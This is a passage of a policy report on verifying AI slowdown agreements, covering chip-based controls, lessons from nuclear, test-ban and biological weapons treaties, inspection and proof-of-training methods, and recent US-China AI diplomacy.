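To meet that objection, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sharing control over the rules. In the basic version, a few major states or blocs would act as approvers, and chips would accept a new set of rules only if every approver had signed it. Each set would expire after perhaps three months, so owners would have to install updates. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones. Without that option, a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

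Changing the number of required signatures replaces one risk with another. If one approver could extend old rules alone, it could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping its own chips on the looser ones. If two of three approvers had to sign, two could threaten to let the third's chips stop working. A voting system could replace the individual vetoes, but then a large state would demand enough votes to block changes. With ten votes and seven needed to pass a rule, for example, it would insist on at least four.

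Licences for individual chips raise the same problem. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, no government can turn off another's chips, but each can license its own forbidden project. If all of them must sign, none can cheat that way, but each can shut down the others' chips by refusing. Engineers can build either version, but the choice between them depends on whether states fear a rival's secret project more than a rival's veto.

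According to the same report, an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. If one side breaks a verification agreement and the other notices, both can start racing at once. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

A rough calculation illustrates how much a head start affects the incentive to cheat on an agreement. Suppose each side values the existing balance of power at 1, victory in an AI race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government that cheats and has a 75 per cent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as from keeping the agreement. With a 60 per cent chance, it can expect only 0.81. The values are guesses, and a government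 that valued victory at 3 would cheat in both cases.

### The window

Both the American route and the international one become harder as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Today a few companies could put a new feature into almost every leading AI chip. In Ansari's scenarios, this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, as China builds more factories and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware.

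If a full programme started in January 2027 and took five and a half to eight years, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Even the earlier date would miss the pessimistic deadline, and the later one would be only about a year before the optimistic deadline. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive before 2030, as some people in the field expect, the chips would be too late. Petrie and colleagues accept that this may happen, and recommend inspections and other quicker methods in the meantime.

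The window matters most for rules that the United States imposes alone. Once Chinese factories can supply the world, Washington will no longer be able to force a feature on buyers who don't want it. A treaty that included China would depend less on American control, because Beijing could order Huawei to install the same hardware. The other parties would then have to monitor Chinese chip factories, since any state that can make its own chips can leave the treaty by producing chips without the locks.

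## What arms control shows: nuclear, nuclear-test and biological weapons treaties

Governments have negotiated for eighty years, with mixed results, over weapons that a rival could make in ordinary-looking factories and laboratories. Inspectors now check civilian nuclear plants in most of the world. A network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests, but the treaty it was set up under has never come into force. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 but has no inspectors.

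### Nuclear safeguards

The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1946 a committee of American officials and scientists concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using civilian plants to make bombs, and proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. Under it, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not let foreigners run its nuclear industry. Better instruments would not have settled the dispute, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

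In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed a different bargain, in which countries would get help with nuclear power if they let inspectors check that they were not diverting material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to run the scheme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

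In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that states accepted this intrusion because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector who sees everything in a power station learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and that a preventive attack was therefore unnecessary.

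However, the treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, and the two superpowers pressed weaker states to join. Nuclear safeguards are therefore poor evidence that two equally strong rivals would let each other's inspectors in.

Safeguards also failed badly in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. It showed inspectors the nuclear material it had declared while working on a bomb in buildings they did not visit, some of them at the same research centre as the declared material. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much greater powers. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on far more of their nuclear industry. They also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can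 reveal traces of enriched uranium.

The sampling was a technical advance, but the main failure before 1991 was institutional. The IAEA already had the right to ask for special inspections but had never used it to look for a hidden plant. Its member governments had been content for it to check only what states declared. An AI inspectorate that only counted registered chips would have the same weakness.

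### A test ban with sensors but no legal force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network uses seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and air samplers that detect radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), reports that over 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities are running and that the network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the organisation as confident that it can identify "any militarily relevant nuclear test anywhere on the planet".

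The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Although 179 states have ratified it, nine of the 44 are not among them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

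Critics warned from the start that requiring 44 specific states to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would endanger it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only about 10 per cent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, needed ratification by any 65 states and came into force in 1997.

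The US Senate voted against the test ban in 1999. Opponents argued that very small tests might escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. Engineers have since built most of the monitoring network, but the Senate has not voted again. India objected in 1996 that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, an objection that better monitoring could not resolve. Russia blames the United States' unwillingness to bind itself, according to Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The missing ratifications are a clear case of politics holding back an arms control treaty even though the monitoring technology works.

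Even so, states mostly observe the ban. The CTBTO counts tests on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested this century. But this restraint is voluntary. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. On-site inspections could help settle the dispute if it is about explosions too small for the sensors to identify, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. The political failure to bring it into force therefore also leaves the verification system incomplete.

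An earlier treaty shows that better measurement can sometimes help. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the agreement spent the Reagan years "in Senate limbo, mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured an explosion at each. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification rules. The joint measurements addressed a technical objection, but relations had also improved enough for the two governments to allow the visits.

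### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance. Many countries then thought such weapons had little military use, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). That view became harder to believe once defectors revealed that the Soviet Union, a member of the convention, had run a huge secret weapons programme.

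In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. States would declare certain facilities each year, and inspectors would routinely visit some of them. The members' executive council could vote to investigate if there was evidence of a violation.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and said no changes could make it acceptable. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the list kept changing. States would declare only a fraction of these sites, and inspectors would visit only a fraction of those declared.

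Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 300 of them and receives 30 visits a year. A site picked at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of a visit each year. But a government would put a secret weapons laboratory at an undeclared site, which would never receive a routine visit. An investigation could reach that site, but only after somebody had found evidence against it.

Mahley contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Companies therefore produce those ingredients in a limited number of recognisable plants that inspectors can list and visit regularly. An undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could work on weapons.

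His other main objection was that visits would expose secrets. A drug factory's capacity shows how much its owner expects to sell, and the layout of its equipment may explain why it is more efficient than a competitor's. In a joint statement by members of the drug industry's trade association and the Federation of American Scientists, Klotz and colleagues report that the industry accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but opposed the routine visits, which the scientists considered essential. According to Seachrist, industry officials also argued that visits would be useless because a plant with advance notice could flush its systems with bleach.

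The claims that inspectors would learn too much and that they would find nothing are consistent, because a factory's operators can wash away a bacterial culture but can't hide the factory's size.

The US government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so the most national security information at risk. Weeks later, press reports revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet as part of its defensive research. Industry lobbying probably weakened the draft, but the government had its own reasons to reject it.

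Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks to oppose the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" it. If Harris was right, the obstacle to this protocol was political, because a different president could have supported the same text with the same technology.

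But in 2001 no one could have produced a protocol that reliably caught a determined cheat, so Mahley's doubts about detection had a technical basis. His claim about secrets is more open to dispute. CSIS (2004) describes American industry experts who believed inspectors could monitor the convention effectively without compromising trade or defence secrets, and who were planning trial inspections to test this. A government that wanted a protocol could have run such trials before rejecting one.

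Members of the convention are still discussing how to strengthen it. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a working group in Geneva that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### When inspections make a state less safe

Mahley's worry about exposing secrets is an example of a general problem. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often gain by agreeing to limit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare because monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the monitored state that its rival would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

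A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. State A monitors State B, which might arm in secret. Under an agreement, each gets 5 points. If B arms undetected, it gets 8. If A detects the arming, the two return to an arms race and B gets 2. If the chance of detection is p, cheating gives B an average of 8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p points. B keeps the agreement only if that average is no more than 5, so p must be at least 0.5.

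State A would get 3 points from an arms race if it knew nothing about B's defences. But the inspections that raise p also reveal B's weaknesses to A, which raises the value of breaking the agreement to 3 + 5p. A keeps the agreement only if 3 + 5p is at most 5, so p can be at most 0.4. No level of inspection satisfies both states. Dividing the 10 points differently does not help either, as long as B gets more than the 2 points it would get from an arms race.

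Suppose engineers invent an instrument that reveals half as much about B's defences for the same chance of detection. Breaking the agreement is then worth 3 + 2.5p to A, and p can be as high as 0.8, so any inspection scheme with a detection chance between 0.5 and 0.8 works. The new instrument removes what had looked like a political obstacle, B's refusal to admit inspectors, even though it is no better at catching cheats than the old one. A satellite that gave A a 50 per cent chance of detection without B's help would also solve the problem.

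Each outcome has happened before. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies it had. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that had concealed those programmes also ran his bodyguard, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him.

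The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best example of technology easing the problem. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor only partly explains the treaty's success. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

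Coe and Vaynman claim that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They attribute domestic opposition largely to the same trade-off between detecting cheating and revealing other information, since hawks would have less to object to if monitoring were good enough. On this view, much of the apparently political difficulty of arms control is technical.

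The test ban fits this theory poorly, because its sensors expose few secrets and it still lacks nine ratifications. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the sensors may miss very small tests and that the major powers observe the ban anyway. But India objected to the treaty's terms. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be open to a deal before verification matters. Better monitoring technology helps two governments that want an agreement but fear inspections, though it does little for a government that expects to win the race.

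### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

Some proposals for governing AI take the IAEA as their model, because chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways. But Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail. They classify 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how many other activities depend on the technology:

| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
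|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with varied monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom-right cell, which they call a "dead zone". An inspector would need to look deep inside an AI system to learn its purpose, and might then learn about every weapon and product that uses it. A data centre can serve banks, hospitals and an army at once, so inspecting it could reveal far more than inspecting a nuclear power station.

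This argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles but would have sacrificed the civilian benefits. A limit on training would also sacrifice civilian benefits, though far fewer if it affected only a few of the largest runs.

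Another difference is that governments built the first nuclear industries, whereas companies produced 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning systems of 2022, according to Bernabei and colleagues. An AI treaty would therefore have to protect trade secrets from the start. The chemical industry's experience shows that this need not prevent a treaty. The industry helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, under which a plant and its inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. Large training clusters are also more like chemical plants than biological laboratories, because they are few and recognisable.

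AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given AI ability requires, but better software does not similarly reduce the roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb takes. The IAEA's statute took three years to negotiate. If talks on a compute threshold took as long, a threshold chosen at the start would be about 23 times too high by the end, at the rate of algorithmic improvement Epoch AI estimated.

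Finally, anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another in minutes. Inspectors can set back a country's bomb programme by removing its plutonium, but they cannot know whether they have deleted every copy of a model. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did. Chip inspections are therefore much better suited to preventing new models than to recalling existing ones. Recalling a model is more like monitoring the thousands of biological laboratories.

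AI may be easier to inspect than older weapons in one respect. A program can do the inspecting, and both sides can check its code line by line to confirm that it reports only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers everything in the room. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. Such code could help verify AI agreements, as the factory sensor did for missiles.

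The demonstration relied on secure hardware of a kind already in Nvidia's recent chips. Harack thinks such hardware is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but would not trust it with state secrets if the United States or China were seriously trying to break it. A stronger system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

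## Verifying an agreed slowdown between the United States and China

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, by law or by agreement. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support work on this. The letter treats both the technical and the governance tools as missing, and adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request but points out that it concerns preparation and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

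Eight days later, AI Frontiers disputed the technical part of this diagnosis. It argued that the United States and China could check a slowdown with existing methods and lack only the political will.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Under "whole-lab inspection", a proposal from AI Frontiers, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors would mainly need login access to these existing systems, and they could use AI agents to search the records for anything suspicious.

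This access would let inspectors enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips alone. If a deal forbade AI systems from designing their own successors without human control, inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and how much compute a company uses to run its own models internally. Other rules might cover post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model skills such as coding. Inspectors could test a model before and after this stage and block its release if its general ability had risen too much, while still allowing safety training or narrow medical work.

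Companies and governments would object to inspectors learning their secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak. Employees move between companies and describe breakthroughs on internal chat, and a state can bribe insiders or hack systems to get what it cannot learn from gossip. Inspections would therefore give a rival little information that it could not get by spying.

The reply fairly describes how badly AI companies protect their trade secrets, but it understates what inspectors would gain. An inspector with access to the code would legally see everything, every day, while a spy takes fragments and risks arrest. The reply also covers only commercial secrets. If an AI company works for an army or an intelligence agency, its logs may reveal military plans, and the article does not discuss how inspectors would handle those.

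The article's historical example has a similar limit. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades, but the treaties allowed the hosts to cover the warheads during the count, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not how they worked. Reading an AI company's code is closer to studying a bomb's blueprints, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets applies fully.

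Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between rival states, so any estimate of its reliability is a guess. A government could order a company to keep a second, false set of logs for the inspectors. That would be risky, because hundreds of engineers would have to tell the same false story to people who could question them at any time. But the host government would control the inspectors' visas and could pressure any employee who talked to them.

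If one side refused or ended inspections, AI Frontiers suggests that the other could still slow its rival down through export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of chip suppliers. Those measures might work, but they are a substitute for verification. They also risk escalating conflict, a danger the article gives as a reason for a slowdown.

### How to check a deal with today's chips

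Whole-lab inspection covers companies that both sides know about. A complete check would also have to establish that there are no others. Part of the check could use less intrusive methods.

Verification would start with each government declaring its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and their power supply. Inspectors would count a sample and compare the declared total with the chipmakers' production and sales records. According to AI Frontiers, the supply chain is concentrated enough for auditors to work out confidently how many chips exist. This is plausible for the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia but harder for Huawei's. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips, and Washington would need access to Chinese factories to settle the question. Sales records also identify only the first buyer, so inspectors could not use them to locate chips already smuggled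 into China.

Next, each side would search for sites that the other had not declared. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Each government can collect this evidence without the other's permission. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but these methods reveal little about what the machines are doing.

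To check whether declared data centres are training models, inspectors have to go inside, where they can look at the cables. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly have to exchange updates to all its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes, whereas a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of chips just large enough to serve a finished model and allow only slow links between them. At one gigabit a second, each 200-gigabyte exchange would take about 27 minutes, which makes ordinary training impractical if the groups need to exchange updates every ten seconds.

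Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. If the groups exchange updates every 500 steps, and each step takes ten seconds, they work for 83 minutes between exchanges and lose only about a quarter of their time to the slow link. Slow links alone would then no longer stop training, so inspectors would need to record the traffic.

They could also check what a data centre claims to have done by repeating some of it:

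1. The owner saves the code, the data and regular copies of the model during each job.
2. At the time, it gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records, so that it cannot invent different ones later.
3. Inspectors choose pieces of the work at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats those pieces and compares the results.

If the owner has split its work into 10,000 equal pieces and falsified 2 per cent of them, repeating 150 pieces chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece, and would use only 1.5 per cent as much compute as the original work. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides would verify and that would run computations without revealing private data. It could repeat the chosen pieces, and inspectors would see whether the results matched without reading the model or the customers' files.

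This is the least mature part of the check. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so even an honest repeat may not match exactly. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat might hide something within it. Ansari rates proof of training, a version of this method, as still needing research. As with FlexHEG's records, inspectors must also account for every idle hour, or the owner could run work without recording it.

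### Why experts disagree about whether the tools are ready

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, published in July 2025, considers several kinds of agreement and estimates which ones states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
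| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A slowdown is a rule for computing in data centres, so on this estimate nobody could verify one now. This only partly contradicts AI Frontiers, because the Oxford report deliberately considers a hard case. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even those uses in detail. Under the last two assumptions, a state cannot let a rival's inspectors read everything,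 so it needs devices that prove compliance while keeping the content secret, and these do not exist yet.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty on the opposite assumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and leave tamper-resistant devices for later. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many authors, although the report notes that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it.

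The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the two governments would be willing to reveal. They could start with existing tools if they accepted Chinese inspectors at OpenAI and American inspectors at DeepSeek. Otherwise they would have to wait for new devices, which a five-year programme beginning in January 2027 would deliver around the start of 2032.

### What the treaty would forbid

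Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

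The limit of 16 fits the compute thresholds well. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP but nearly seven years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of one small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule but could not realistically break the ban.

The ban is strict enough that it would have stopped the training of both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes and because better algorithms will get more capability from each operation. The treaty would still let people use existing AI models.

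A low limit also makes cheating harder to detect. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly diverted 2 per cent of its work for six months, it could complete a run of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the limit. Inspectors would have to repeat about 150 random pieces of the work to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that diversion. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only about 0.2 per cent of the work, so inspectors would have to repeat about 1,400 pieces to have the same chance of finding it.

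The treaty would also forbid some AI research, because better algorithms could make AI more capable without a large training run. Officials would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers. It is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a few small experiments that satellites and chip counts would not detect.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction.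 A government that thinks extinction is unlikely would weigh the drawbacks very differently.

### What could stay hidden

Breaking the treaty's ban within three months would take about 430 H100s. They would draw roughly half a megawatt, which would not look unusual in a factory or a large office building. A state could almost certainly hide one such cluster.

A smaller secret training run might not matter, because the resulting model would be weaker than ones anyone could already download in 2025, unless its developers had much better algorithms. A secret run on the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 20,000 H100s more than six months, is much more dangerous and harder to hide. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000. If all of them were H100s and China had gathered them in one place, it could have finished such a run in four weeks. But the site would have drawn 175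 megawatts, and many people would have known about the effort because the chips had to be collected from so many buyers.

Cheating gets easier as algorithms improve. After three years of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a run equivalent to the one with 20,000 chips would need about 900, drawing just over a megawatt. A treaty that slowed research would also slow this decline, but only if scientists in secret projects also obeyed it.

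*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) proposes a test for slowdown agreements, which is whether each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a secret project would need twelve months to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors need four months to discover it and the other country needs five to restart its own programme, there are three months to spare. If better algorithms shorten the secret project to eight months, the deal becomes unsafe even though the inspectors are as good as before, because discovery and restart still take nine months. The parties would then have to inspect more often or keep their own programmes ready to restart, but a programme that can restart quickly makes the other side nervous.

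The same work applies its test to Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote "AI 2027". In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. If a five-year effort to develop verification devices began in 2027, the devices would be ready in about 2032, three years before the pause. From 2029 until then, the two governments would need inspectors and other crude methods. The schedule would fail if AI reached the level of top experts much sooner than 2035.

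Secret military computing is a more immediate gap. Either side could use military data centres for forbidden training if a deal left them out, but including them would require letting inspectors into some of the most secret buildings in both countries. One compromise is to let inspectors check only the number of chips and the speed of the links at these sites. Each military would then reveal how much computing power it had, but not how it used it.

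### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term.

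The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis channels could make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). Two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

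On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were visibly friendly, but that their disputes over chips and export controls remained. That day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

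Bessent afterwards named one concrete result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

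The pledge on military decisions is in the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. Neither country can look inside the other's command systems, yet the two leaders made the promise, probably because they gave up little by making it. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep the decision to start a war. Each side would give up much more in a slowdown, so each would want much better evidence that the other was complying.

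Better evidence of China's compliance would not have removed Trump's stated objection. A leader who fears that China would cheat might change his mind if inspectors could rule out cheating. But if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, even a slowdown that both sides obey perfectly is a disadvantage, because it gives China a chance to catch up.

### Who would accept second place

A freeze on frontier development would put China at a disadvantage by leaving American companies with the better models and, on Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate, roughly ten times as much computing power. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

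The obvious way for Washington to throttle China is to restrict its access to chips, and it has already tightened controls on chip exports and on remote access to chips abroad. But threatening to withhold chips is less effective if Beijing does not want them, and weak Chinese demand for H200s suggests that it does not want those. Restricting chipmaking equipment would give Washington more leverage because Chinese factories cannot easily replace it, but this would require Dutch cooperation.

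A threat also works as a bargaining tool only if the person making it can withdraw it. If the AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban on Blackwell sales becomes law, the president could not offer those chips in return for inspections during that time.

The terms of a deal could make it easier for China to accept second place. A limit on the size of training runs applies equally to both countries, unlike a cap that lets each keep its present share of the world's compute. China would still have fewer chips for running finished models, but it would know that American companies were not training much stronger ones. The United States would have to accept a shrinking lead in new models, one of the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

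Xi's calls for coordination do not show whether Beijing would keep such a deal. The country that is behind gains from a slowdown whether or not it cares about safety, so China would ask for one even if it were insincere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason for optimism: at least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as though it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. It also warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

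Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept developing biological weapons. Beijing could provide stronger evidence through a moderate concession, either disclosing Huawei's chip production or letting foreign inspectors into one large commercial data centre. Washington could make a matching offer. A refusal by either government would also be informative, though it might reflect fear of espionage rather than a plan to cheat.

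### Slowing down at home

The United States could slow its own companies without asking China, and the AI Futures Project says that Washington could require this with almost no preparation. Verification would certainly be easier than under an agreement with China, because American officials can demand records, question employees under oath and fine companies that lie. They also would not need to hide anything from foreign inspectors.

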